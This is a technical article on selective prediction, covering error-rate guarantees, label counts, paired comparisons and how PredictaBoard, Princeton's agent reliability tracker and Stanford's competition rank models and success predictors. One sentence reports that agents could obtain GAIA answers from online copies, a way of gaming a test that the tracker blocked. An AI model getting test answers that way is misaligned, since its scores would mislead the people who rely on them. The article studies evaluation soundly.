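The estimated β was 0.006, so the correction lowered the tolerated error rate only from 10% to 9.4%. Learn then Test is stricter because its guarantee has to hold for nearly every threshold set that could be drawn. This makes it a better fit for someone who draws only one such set and then relies on the threshold chosen from it. The average guarantee is a better fit for an organisation that chooses many thresholds and cares about its total number of errors.

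### What the guarantees assume

These methods assume that new instances come from the same distribution as the data used to set the threshold. The binomial calculations also need the instances to be independent. If users start asking harder questions or the vendor updates the model, the guarantee no longer applies, and the methods don't detect the change. Partly for this reason, PredictaBoard also tests pairs on tasks unlike those its predictors were trained on.

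Rafe and Das measured the effect of one such change by adding 200 customer requests that fitted none of the 150 categories, so any category assigned to them was wrong. At a threshold that kept the error rate on ordinary requests near 5%, Jev accepted 31% of the added requests. Kev-9B accepted only 1.5% of them, but it also accepted fewer ordinary requests (61%, compared with 92% for Jev). If one request in ten fitted no category, Jev's error rate on all the requests it accepted would be about 8%.

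Adding a "none of these" option reduced Jev's false acceptances to 19.5% and barely changed its coverage of ordinary requests. A user who expects requests that fit none of the other options should include examples of them in the data used to set the threshold.

### How many instances a claim needs

Suppose the model makes no errors on n accepted instances. If its true error rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim an error rate below ε with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

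n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 1%, n is 299. A convenient approximation is 3 ÷ ε. Each failure raises the requirement:

| ε | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The 299 instances are those accepted at a single threshold fixed in advance. A pair that covers 20% of instances needs about 1,500 labelled instances to get 299 accepted ones, and trying several thresholds raises that number further.

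A good pair can also fail the test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of no failures in 299 accepted instances is only 22%. With 1,049 accepted instances, the test allows five failures, but the same pair passes only 57% of the time. With a benchmark of a few hundred items, we can therefore report a coverage at ε = 1%, but we can't show that the error rate will stay below 1%.

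Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran into these limits in September 2026 with PriceCheck, a method for deciding which of a language model's maths answers to release. Its predictors are checks on the answer, such as solving the problem again and seeing whether the results agree. They tested a fixed list of 23 rules for combining the checks, with a Bonferroni correction and 95% confidence, on 15 different splits of 2,326 answers. The last column below gives the number of accepted answers a rule needs to pass with no errors:

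| Error limit | Splits with a guaranteed rule | Average coverage, counting failed splits as zero | Accepted answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 of 15 | 78.9% | 304 |
| 1.5% | 15 of 15 | 76.1% | 406 |
| 1% | 15 of 15 | 72.1% | 611 |
| 0.75% | 12 of 15 | 57.0% | 815 |
| 0.5% | 5 of 15 | 23.2% | 1,224 |

Ten of the splits used about half the answers to choose the rule. Passing at 0.5% takes at least 1,224 accepted answers, and those splits had fewer than that in total, so no predictor could have passed on them. The five splits that passed used about four fifths of the answers to choose the rule.

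The true requirement is higher, because the 2,326 answers came from five related models attempting the same 500 problems. A problem that misleads one model is likely to mislead the others, so the answers aren't independent. When Lee and colleagues also calculated the error limits with each problem counted once, the limits were wider.

Predicting coverage takes far fewer labels than guaranteeing an error rate. From 100 labelled answers, at least eight of them wrong, Lee and colleagues estimated how often each check agrees with right answers and with wrong ones. For example, on the full data, solving the problem again with the larger of two models agreed with 80% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. They used these rates to estimate the share of successes (s) and the share of failures (t) that each rule would accept, then calculated its coverage as a·s + (1 − a)·t. Across 118 rules, predicted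 coverage had a rank correlation of 0.97 with observed coverage.

That figure means the predictions put the rules in nearly the right order, but the individual coverage predictions may still be inaccurate. The selective error is much harder to predict from so few labels because it depends on the wrong answers, and the sample has only eight. A rule that rejects all eight could still accept up to 31% of wrong answers in general, at 95% confidence. A sample of 100 is enough to decide which rules are worth testing, but the test needs hundreds more.

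### Comparing two pairs

To find out whether one pair really covers more than another, the evaluator should put an interval on the difference in coverage:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement.
2. Calculate both pairs' coverage on that same draw.
3. Record the difference, and repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the recorded differences as the interval.

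If the thresholds came from separate data, each repetition should also redraw those data and choose the thresholds again. Otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty from choosing the thresholds, which moved Kev-9B from 12% to 2%.

Using the same draw for both pairs makes the difference between their coverages more precise, because the same instances tend to be hard for both and that shared variation cancels. Suppose each coverage has a standard error of three points and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then three points, compared with 4.2 if they were independent. A gap of seven points would be statistically significant, even though the two separate 95% intervals, each about six points either way, would overlap. Rafe and Das give paired intervals for differences in accuracy but only separate ones for coverage, so overlap between those coverage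 intervals doesn't show that two models are equal.

Resampling should keep related instances together. The workflow test has five questions about each scenario, so Rafe and Das resampled whole scenarios. Intervals for coverage can be very lopsided, because a few failures near the threshold can remove a large block of accepted instances. For example, Gemma-4-31B with stated probabilities covered 97% of the customer requests at ε = 5%, with an interval from 65% to 100%.

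Comparing many pairs produces some apparent differences by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with the strictest threshold and loosening the threshold step by step for the rest. In the workflow test, Kev-9B was 1.9 points less accurate than Jev, with an interval from −4.0 to 0.1. After Holm's correction, the p-value was 0.37, which is far from significant even though the interval barely includes zero.

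### Picking the best of many

The highest-scoring pair's score is too high on average, because the pair won partly by luck. If 27 equally good pairs have independent errors in their scores, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of two points, a winning pair whose true coverage is 50% would score about 54%. The number of pairs grows quickly, since ten models and five predictors make 50.

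*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies this problem for public rankings, where outsiders don't know how many versions a company tried. It cites a case where Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so 27 of them inflate the top score less than 27 unrelated models would. In the scenarios the paper considers, they inflate it as much as 5 to 19 independent attempts would.

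They then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by average accuracy on six benchmarks. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one directly below it, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden attempts. Of the three supported claims, the one for third place would lose that support if the company had tried three or more variants. A ranking by coverage at a strict ε depends on fewer instances than a ranking by accuracy, so it is likely to be even less certain.

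Correcting for related variants requires knowing how strongly their scores are correlated, and agreement on individual questions can be a misleading measure of this. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 over all questions but only 0.46 for the average score. The smaller of the two benchmarks in that test had 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the variance in the average. A ranking of pairs should use the correlation between their coverages.

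An evaluator who controls the data can avoid most of the bias from picking the best of many model-predictor pairs by choosing the winner on one set of instances and scoring it once on a fresh set. A reader of someone else's ranking can ask how many pairs the entrant tried and apply a Bonferroni correction for that number. The correction is conservative, but it is valid however closely related the pairs are.

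### Groups that an average hides

A pair can keep its overall error rate within ε and still far exceed it for some users. If the error rate is 4% on 90% of accepted instances and 14% on the other 10%, the overall rate is 5%. Coverage can vary just as much between users.

Yao and colleagues used a single threshold of 0.9 for all 51 languages. OpenAI's model, gpt-6-luna, correctly recognised "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. Only the English request passed. The same pattern appeared in all three models:

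| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage, lowest language | 27% | 33% | 48% |
| Selective error, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Selective error, highest language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

Coverage was lower in every other language than in English. Lower accuracy explains only part of this. On items that a model got right in both languages, the English version passed more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. A standard calibration measure did not reveal the problem for gpt-6-luna. Calibration error in every other language was within 1.8 points of the English figure, while coverage differed by up to 32 points.

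The requests were originally in English, so translation might have caused the gap. Yao and colleagues checked this with requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages and people then translated into English. On items the model got right in both versions, the English translations passed 25 to 33 points more often than the originals.

A different task was to judge how two sentences relate, in 15 languages. The error rate on this task varied as much as the coverage. At the same threshold of 0.9, gpt-6-luna was wrong on 29% of the Urdu pairs it accepted.

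Coverage can still differ between groups when each has its own threshold. With a threshold fitted to 5% error in each language, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher than the average of the other languages. The models were also less accurate on average in the other languages, which by itself lowers coverage at a fixed error limit. Translating each request into English first reduced the gap to between 7 and 14 points.

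Separate guarantees for each group also multiply the number of labels. Yao and colleagues tried the scanning method for each language at ε = 5% with 90% confidence. The figures show how often it found a threshold that passed:

| Labelled items per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
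| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

At 300 items per language, 51 languages need 15,300 labels. An evaluator who can't collect that many should still report coverage and selective error, with intervals, for each large group at the threshold in use. They should make no claim about groups with too few accepted instances.

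## How PredictaBoard and similar benchmarks rank pairs

PredictaBoard ranks pairs of a model and a success predictor by the share of test questions a user could give to the model while meeting a required accuracy. A public reliability tracker at Princeton instead reports accuracy and predictor quality in separate columns, and a public competition at Stanford ranks only the predictors.

### The models, questions and predictors

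Pacchiardi and colleagues collected question-by-question results for 41 language models. They took results for 38 open models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from the MMLU-Pro team. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with up to ten options per question, and PredictaBoard uses 11,383 of its questions. The 38 open models also have results on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

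The supplied predictors see only the text of the question. Each one turns the text into numbers in one of four ways:

- counts of the words it contains (n-grams)
- Word2Vec, an older neural method that represents each word by a list of numbers
- FastText, which also uses parts of words
- an OpenAI embedding, which a much larger neural network computes from the whole text

One of three classifiers then estimates the chance of success from those numbers. Two are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and differ in how they penalise large weights. The paper labels them l1 and l2, but its table of settings lists each with the other's penalty, so the labels may be swapped. The third classifier is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The 41 models, four text representations and three classifiers make 492 pairs.

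Fixed random splits divide MMLU-Pro into questions for training predictors, choosing between them, and testing. BBH is not used for training, so it tests how well predictors work on unfamiliar tasks. Predictors may use the model's activations but not its answers. None of the supplied predictors uses activations. Researchers can train a new predictor on the stored results without running any of the models, or pair a new model with the supplied predictors.

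Most of the 41 models are weak. Their accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranges from 11% to 76%, with a median of 32%. Even with a perfect predictor, the median model could reach only 40% coverage at ε = 20%.

### Why the less accurate pair wins the opening example

The paper opens with two example pairs. System A is right 66% of the time, and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B is right 50% of the time, and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.029. B's pair ranks higher because it has larger coverage at error limits of 1%, 5% and 10%.

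Comparing A and B requires a baseline as well as their Brier scores. A predictor that always gave the model's overall accuracy as its probability of success would score 0.224 for A and 0.25 for B. A's predictor reduces that error by about two fifths, and B's reduces it by nearly nine tenths.

Coverage depends on where the failures rank. A failure can score as high as a success only if the two predictions add at least 0.5 to the total squared error. B's average squared error is 0.029, so on a toy dataset of 17 or fewer instances its total is below 0.5, and every success ranks above every failure. B therefore covers half the instances at each of the three limits. A can cover less than half only if a failure ranks in its top half. The result also depends on the limits being strict, because A covers every instance once the user tolerates 34% errors.

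### The ranking rule and where the threshold comes from

PredictaBoard's main score is the predictably valid region (PVR), its name for coverage at a tolerated error rate ε. Pacchiardi and colleagues report it at required accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 (ε = 20%, 10% and 5%). They use the lowest threshold that meets the requirement, which gives the largest valid coverage. They also report AUARC, which averages over all coverages and has the weaknesses of any whole-curve score.

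The caption of the example plot in the PredictaBoard paper mistakenly gives two systems' rejection rates as 80% and 60%, which would make the second system better. The plot labels these figures as non-rejection rates, and PredictaBoard's project page confirms that the first system has the larger coverage.

The paper doesn't describe fixing the threshold on separate data. The PVR comes directly from the accuracy-rejection curve of the test split, so it partly reflects luck in the ranking. An entrant could avoid this by choosing the threshold on the validation split and reporting both coverage and error on the test split.

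This matters most at the strictest required accuracy. Prompt numbers in the paper's examples go up to 2,162, so the test split probably has a little over 2,000 questions. Every published PVR is a whole multiple of 1/99, which suggests that the authors sampled each curve at 100 evenly spaced points, with a little over 20 questions per step. A PVR of 2% at a required accuracy of 0.95 would then be based on about 44 questions with at most two failures. Supporting a claim of less than 5% error with two failures requires 124 accepted questions.

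At a required accuracy of 0.8, the sample is much larger. For the GPT-4o pairs, a rough calculation gives a standard error of about three percentage points in coverage. The paper gives no intervals for PVR, so gaps of a few points are best treated as ties.

### Winkler's score

PredictaBoard also grades predictors separately from models, using AUROC, the Brier score and Winkler's score. Winkler's score corrects the Brier score for the model's accuracy. If the model's accuracy is c and the predictor gives an instance the probability p, the score for that instance is:

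(squared error of predicting c − squared error of predicting p) ÷ scale

The scale is c² when p is at or below c, and (1 − c)² when p is above it. The predictor's overall score is the average of its scores on all instances. A perfect predictor gets 1, and one that always predicts c gets 0, whatever the model's accuracy. A negative score means the predictor did worse than one that always predicts c.

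Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. Its predictor gives three quarters of the questions a probability of 0.85 and the rest 0.45, and both figures are correct on average. The four possible scores are:

| Prediction | Score if the model succeeds | Score if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.64 | −2.56 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | −0.43 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

One failure at a prediction of 0.85 cancels four successes at that same value. The penalty for a failure grows with the predictor's confidence, so an overconfident predictor can easily score below zero.

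This invented predictor has a Winkler's score of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.70, which is about as good as the best predictors in PredictaBoard. Its coverage is 75% at ε = 20% but zero at ε = 10%, because even the questions it marks 0.85 have an error rate of 15%.

### Results on MMLU-Pro

Most predictors did little better than guessing. Only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. XGBoost had the worst Winkler's scores, which Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute to poor calibration.

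The paper lists the five pairs with the largest PVR at each required accuracy. Some pairs qualify more than once, so there are nine in total, all using OpenAI embeddings:

| Model and classifier | Model's accuracy | PVR at 0.8 | PVR at 0.9 | PVR at 0.95 | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), l2 | 75.6% | 80.8% | 22.2% | 0% | 0.850 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), l2 | 75.6% | 84.8% | 19.2% | 0% | 0.850 |
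| GPT-4o (August 2024), l1 | 75.6% | 78.8% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 0.847 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), l1 | 75.6% | 80.8% | 16.2% | 0% | 0.844 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), XGBoost | 75.6% | 74.7% | 12.1% | 2.0% | 0.836 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), XGBoost | 75.6% | 78.8% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 0.838 |
| Tess-v2.5.2-Qwen2-72B, l2 | 55.9% | 24.2% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 0.719 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, l1 | 55.5% | 23.2% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 0.720 |
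| Llama-3-70B-Synthia, l1 | 46.9% | 13.1% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.654 |

PVR drops sharply as the requirement rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and above 0.95 it is close to zero for every predictor, because the predictor must separate successes from failures much better to meet each higher requirement. At GPT-4o's accuracy, it must accept successes at 1.3 times the rate at which it accepts failures to meet a requirement of 0.8, 2.9 times for 0.9, and 6.1 times for 0.95. The invented predictor above reaches 1.9, so it meets only the 0.8 requirement.

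A different pair leads at each required accuracy. The May version of GPT-4o with l2 leads at 0.8, the August version with l2 leads at 0.9, and the August version with l1 leads at 0.95, where both l2 pairs score zero. The lead at 0.8 is only about one standard error. The switch at 0.95 depends on about 110 accepted questions, so a new test split could easily produce a different order.

All nine pairs use models from the top quarter by accuracy, although Llama-3-70B-Synthia is right on the boundary. It makes the list at 0.95, while GPT-4o mini, which is 18 points more accurate at 64.9%, never does. This reversal may be luck, since the PVR is just 2%.

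Changing the predictor can greatly affect the results for a single model. With the same OpenAI embeddings, the August version of GPT-4o has a PVR at 0.9 of 22.2% with one classifier and 5.1% with another. AUARC changes only slightly, from 0.850 to 0.838. Weaker text representations spread the curves further.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also plot two pairs whose curves cross. One pair is the August version of GPT-4o with a predictor that uses word counts. The other is calme-2.1, an open model with an accuracy of 58%, with a predictor that uses OpenAI embeddings. One pair has the larger PVR at 0.8 and the other at 0.9, so the less accurate model is ahead at one of these levels. This happens only when GPT-4o has a poor predictor. With any of the three classifiers that use OpenAI embeddings, GPT-4o is in the top list and calme-2.1 is not.

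The predictors with high AUROCs were all paired with accurate models. For the weak models, no predictor got a Winkler's score above zero, and predictors that used richer text representations did worse than those that used word counts. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the richer predictors overfitted, and that these models are inherently hard to predict. Guessing probably explains part of the difficulty. On a question with ten options, a model that guesses at random is right 10% of the time, and nobody can predict from the question which guesses will be right.

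### Faulty questions among the most confident failures

For the August version of GPT-4o paired with l2, the paper lists the five wrong answers that the predictor was most confident would be right. The paper calls this the best pair at a required accuracy of 0.8, although the May version has a larger PVR in the results. The predictor gave each question a chance of success between 0.938 and 0.968. The questions are short and mostly look easy, and the authors conclude that the model was at fault and the predictor's estimates were reasonable.

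At least two of the five questions are faulty. One asks for another expression equal to 3 × (4 × 7), and three of its options (21 × 4, 7 × 12 and 4 × 21) also equal 84. Another asks for the two basic types of cell and lists both "Procaryotic and Eucaryotic" and "Prokaryotic and Eukaryotic" as options. GPT-4o may have answered either question correctly and still been marked wrong.

Such questions distort the results most when the requirement is strict. This pair has a PVR of zero at 0.95, and at that level the top 1% of the ranking can include only one failure. A few bad answer keys near the top could therefore account for much of the shortfall. Anyone using PredictaBoard to compare predictors at 0.95 or above should first check the highest-ranked failures by hand.

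### Results on unfamiliar questions

On BBH, the largest PVR at 0.8 was 49.5%, for calme-2.1 with FastText and l1. At 0.9 the largest was 4.0%, and at 0.95 every listed pair scored zero. The list still includes a top five at 0.95. Two of those pairs score zero at all three levels and were probably included through an arbitrary tie-break.

Pacchiardi and colleagues take the lower values as a sign that prediction is harder on unfamiliar tasks. They also note that the leading pairs are different, so the MMLU-Pro leaders may not generalise well. The PVRs are weak evidence for both points. GPT-4o has no BBH results, so six of the nine MMLU-Pro leaders could not have appeared in the second list. Accuracy also differs between the two sets. The highest among the open models was 58% on MMLU-Pro and 72.5% on BBH.

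AUROC is better evidence, because a change in accuracy alone does not affect it. AUROCs range from about 0.35 to 0.6 on BBH, compared with about 0.5 to 0.7 on MMLU-Pro. Some predictors on BBH fell below 0.5, which means they tended to rank the models' successes below their failures. Calibration was also worse on BBH.

The best text representation also changed. For calme-2.1 with l1, FastText gave a PVR of 49.5% at 0.8, compared with 37.4% for OpenAI embeddings. The OpenAI embeddings may have picked up patterns specific to MMLU-Pro.

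Predictors may transfer better if questions are described differently. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), partly from the same Cambridge research centre, rates how much of particular abilities each question demands. Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, predictors built on these ratings beat those that used embeddings or fine-tuned models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

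### PredictaBoard's limits and current status

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of PredictaBoard. It has only two datasets and few supplied predictors, all of which work from the question text. The score doesn't include the cost of running the predictor, so an entrant could pair a small model with a far more expensive predictor. It also doesn't penalize rejections, because that would require choosing a penalty for each application. They consider very low error limits essential where failures could be catastrophic, but the current predictors are useless at those limits, so they leave stricter requirements to future versions.

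PredictaBoard also warns of two risks from success predictors in general. Users may mistake a safer system for a safe one and rely on it too much, and attackers could use a predictor to find inputs that make a model fail. The paper says the safety benefits outweigh both risks.

The results cover models from 2024 and earlier. Several newer generations have appeared since, so the results are still useful as a worked example but not for choosing a model today. The current requirements would also be too easy for more accurate models. A model with 90% accuracy has a PVR of 100% at 0.8 and 0.9 with any predictor, so only the result at 0.95 would still measure predictability.

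The first version of the PredictaBoard paper, from February 2025, proposed a leaderboard and mentioned a forthcoming competition. Pacchiardi and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference that July. The project page showed no leaderboard or competition in September 2025, and neither seems to have gone ahead. PredictaBoard is a dataset with code and a scoring rule, so anyone who wants a current ranking has to produce it themselves.

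### Princeton's reliability tracker

Princeton's project scores agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 research and file-handling problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times.

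After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence. This rating is the predictor, and unlike PredictaBoard's predictors, it can be based on everything the agent did. It comes too late to avoid a failed attempt or to prevent harm from an action such as a wrong refund.

The study turns these ratings into three scores, reversed where necessary so that higher is better:

- calibration: one minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, with tasks grouped by confidence
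- discrimination: AUROC
- one minus the Brier score

The last of these is the agent's predictability score. Overall reliability is the average of predictability, consistency across repeated runs, and robustness to rephrased instructions and technical faults. It does not include accuracy or safety. The authors exclude safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Calibration has improved noticeably in the newest models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it has worsened in some recent models.

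Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* orders the 15 agents by overall reliability. The top four in November 2026 are below. The last column is a comparison figure, the score an agent would get by always stating a confidence equal to its own accuracy:

| Place | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Calibration | AUROC | 1 − Brier | 1 − Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
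| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The first-placed agent is less accurate than the next three, and the most accurate agent is in third place with an AUROC barely above chance. If success and failure scores follow the bell curves used earlier for models A and B, the first-placed agent would cover about 40% of tasks at ε = 10%, and the third-placed agent almost none. At ε = 20%, the first-placed agent would cover about 86%, and the third-placed agent all of them. Readers can make this rough estimate from the tracker's columns, but they can't tell from its overall score that the better agent depends on the error limit.

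Higher accuracy alone can improve a Brier score, although the study describes its metrics as independent of accuracy. The tracker gives nine of the 15 agents a predictability score above 0.7, but only three of the 15 do better than constant confidence. Winkler's score would show this shortfall, because the other 12 would probably be near or below zero.

The printed AUROC formula may also understate discrimination. It counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure, while the usual definition gives half credit for ties. An agent that always states the same confidence would score 0 by the printed formula instead of 0.5. Self-rated confidence produces many ties, so the difference could be large if the study's code follows the formula.

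Wrong answer keys affected these results too. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks. Removing those tasks improved predictability for nearly every agent, because an agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Princeton also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from copies online.

### Stanford's competition for predictors

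In Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, each team submits a program that predicts whether AI systems will answer questions correctly. The program receives the question and a description of the system, including the model, the software that runs it and its reasoning setting. It returns a probability of success without running the system. All the test questions come from benchmarks reserved for testing, so every prediction is about an unfamiliar benchmark, as with PredictaBoard's use of BBH.

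The program can learn from a few results on the new benchmark. For each combination of a system and a benchmark with at least 80 questions, the organisers set aside half the questions as a source of labels. They calculate the Brier score of predictions on the other half after giving the program 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 labels. A team may also supply a rule for choosing which labels to request.

The final metric, Brier ALC, is a weighted average of those six scores:

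Brier ALC = 0.1·B₀ + 0.2·B₁ + 0.2·B₃ + 0.2·B₇ + 0.2·B₁₅ + 0.1·B₃₁

Bₙ is the Brier score with n labels, and lower is better. Every combination of system and benchmark counts equally. The weights favour programs that predict well from very few labels, which suits a hospital or school that can run only a handful of tests.

A program can do well on this metric without identifying which questions a system will fail. Suppose a system gets 90% of a benchmark right, and a program predicts (successes + 1) ÷ (labels + 2) for every question. This is 0.5 with no labels, and then an estimate of the system's average accuracy. The program's expected Brier score falls from 0.25 with no labels to 0.093 with 31, and its Brier ALC is 0.134. The organisers' made-up example of an improving predictor scores slightly worse, at 0.140. But the program gives every question the same probability, so its AUROC is 0.5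 and it doesn't help decide what to reject.

The design does prevent some of PredictaBoard's problems. The organisers choose the AI systems, so a team cannot gain by choosing one that is easy to predict. During development, each submission is tested on a fresh sample of the hidden data, which makes it harder to tune a program to one test set. The final evaluation uses the same hidden questions for every team, and the organisers also rerun the code and grade a technical report.

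Entries closed on 20 November 2026, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. The organisers planned oral and poster presentations at the NeurIPS conference in Sydney. No results seem to be public yet.

### What each design rewards and hides

UtilityBench, a benchmark by Lei, Yang and colleagues, penalises errors by severity. The model itself determines when to decline, so the benchmark has no separate predictor and ranks only models.

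| Benchmark | What it ranks | What it rewards | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredictaBoard | Pairs chosen by entrants | Coverage at three fixed error limits | How much of the score comes from the model's accuracy |
| Princeton's tracker | Agents | Repeatable behaviour and accurate self-rated confidence | Coverage at any error limit |
| Stanford AIMS Lab's competition | Predictors | Good probabilities from few labels | Whether a predictor can rank questions within a benchmark |
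| UtilityBench | Models that may decline | Refusing unanswerable questions and avoiding costly errors | Results for users whose questions nearly all have answers |

These benchmarks would treat a nearly useless model differently. Suppose an agent solves the same 2% of tasks every time and reports confidence of 1 on those and 0 on the rest. PredictaBoard would give it a PVR of about 2% at any of its three required accuracies, even if it allowed self-rated confidence. In Princeton's ranking, the agent would have perfect predictability and perfectly consistent outcomes. If its actions were also repeatable and it handled faults and rephrasing well, it could take first place, and only the accuracy column would show how rarely it succeeds. In Stanford's competition, every team could easily predict the agent's results once a few labels had revealed its low success rate, so including it would do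 little to separate good predictors from poor ones. In UtilityBench, a model that declined every question would earn 1 point on each unanswerable question, which make up half the set, and lose 2 on each of the others, for an average of −0.5.

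## Telling whether the model or the predictor earned the score

A pair of a model and a success predictor can rank first because the model is accurate, because its failures follow a pattern that most predictors would find, or because someone built it a better predictor. The reason matters to a buyer because an accurate model is useful with any predictor, while a good predictor might work just as well on a cheaper model. One score isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and PredictaBoard's results for GPT-4o showed how much the predictor alone can change the score.

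### Scoring every model with every predictor

1. Use the same test instances and the same tolerated error rate ε for every pair.
2. Train each predictor separately for each model, with the same number of labelled results. A predictor learns one model's failures, so a copy trained on another model's results starts at a disadvantage.
3. Put the coverages in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each predictor.
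4. Compare the models within each column, where the predictor is the same.
5. Compare the models again, each with its own best predictor. Choose that predictor on separate instances, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.
6. Divide each coverage by the model's coverage ceiling, a ÷ (1 − ε) for accuracy a, capped at 100%.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Model M is right 80% of the time and model N 75%. One predictor reads only the question, and the other uses the model's confidence in its answer. The table gives coverage at ε = 10%:

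| | Question-text predictor | Confidence predictor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 50% | 70% | 88.9% |
| Model N | 65% | 55% | 83.3% |

N is better with the first predictor and M with the second. This could happen if N fails on recognisable kinds of question, while M's failures are scattered but come with low confidence. M is the better choice for a user who can choose any predictor, since it leads 70% to 65%. N is the better choice for a user who has to decide before running the model, because only the question text is available then.

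M's best pair leads N's best pair by five points, but there is no single correct way to divide that lead between the model and the predictor. Suppose we start from N with the question-text predictor. If we switch to M first, the score falls 15 points, then rises 20 when we change the predictor. If we change the predictor first, the score falls 10 points, then rises 15 when we switch to M. The effect of changing the model is therefore −15 or +15, depending on the order. Averaging over the predictors doesn't help, since both models average 60%. An evaluator should therefore publish the score for every pair of model and predictor.

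In the best pairs, M reaches 79% of its ceiling and N reaches 78%. Their predictors therefore do about equally well relative to what is possible, and M's lead comes almost entirely from its higher accuracy.

### A real grid from medical imaging

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared nine predictors on five open models that answer questions about medical images, using three question sets. No predictor had the best AUROC in more than a third of the 15 combinations of model and question set.

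The table shows two of the models on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-ray, CT and MRI images. The figures are coverage at an error limit of ε = 20%, which Learn then Test guarantees with 95% confidence. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's word probabilities were. BICR and InternalInspector are probes of the model's internal states, first trained on questions about everyday photographs and then retrained on medical questions.

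| Predictor | InternVL3.5-14B (72.3% accurate) | Qwen3-VL-8B (68.4% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 47.8% | 33.5% |
| Token entropy | 45.2% | 0% |
| BICR | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| InternalInspector | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| BICR, retrained | 70.0% | 64.9% |
| InternalInspector, retrained | 62.8% | 60.1% |

InternVL leads with the first two predictors and Qwen with the next two. The guarantee doesn't cause this reversal. With ordinary thresholds from separate data, InternVL still leads with P(True), by 65.3% to 46.7%, and Qwen still leads with BICR, by 68.2% to 54.7%.

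Before retraining, the less accurate Qwen also wins when each model is paired with its best predictor in the table, reaching 64% of its ceiling compared with 53% for InternVL. After retraining, both reach about 76% or 77%, and InternVL leads. Qwen's earlier advantage therefore came mostly from how well the available predictors suited it, rather than from its failures being much more predictable than InternVL's. All these figures come from one split of 2,094 questions, so a lead of a few points could easily reverse on another split.

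None of these predictors, retrained or not, gave any guaranteed coverage to the least accurate model, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which was right 47.5% of the time on SLAKE. At that accuracy, a predictor must accept successes at at least 4.4 times the rate at which it accepts failures to keep errors among accepted answers within a 20% limit.

### What the distance to the ceiling consists of

A pair far below its ceiling may have a poor predictor, or the model's failures may be impossible to foresee. Rabanser and Papernot separate the possible causes. They fix the coverage and measure the gap between the best possible accuracy at that coverage and the actual accuracy. Averaged over all coverages, this gap is excess AURC. They prove that it is no larger than the sum of these terms:

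- Irreducible noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted instances, because the input doesn't settle the answer.
- Approximation error is how far the model falls short of that classifier on the accepted instances.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong instances. It compares the model's average chance of success on the accepted instances with its average chance on the same number of instances where success is most likely.
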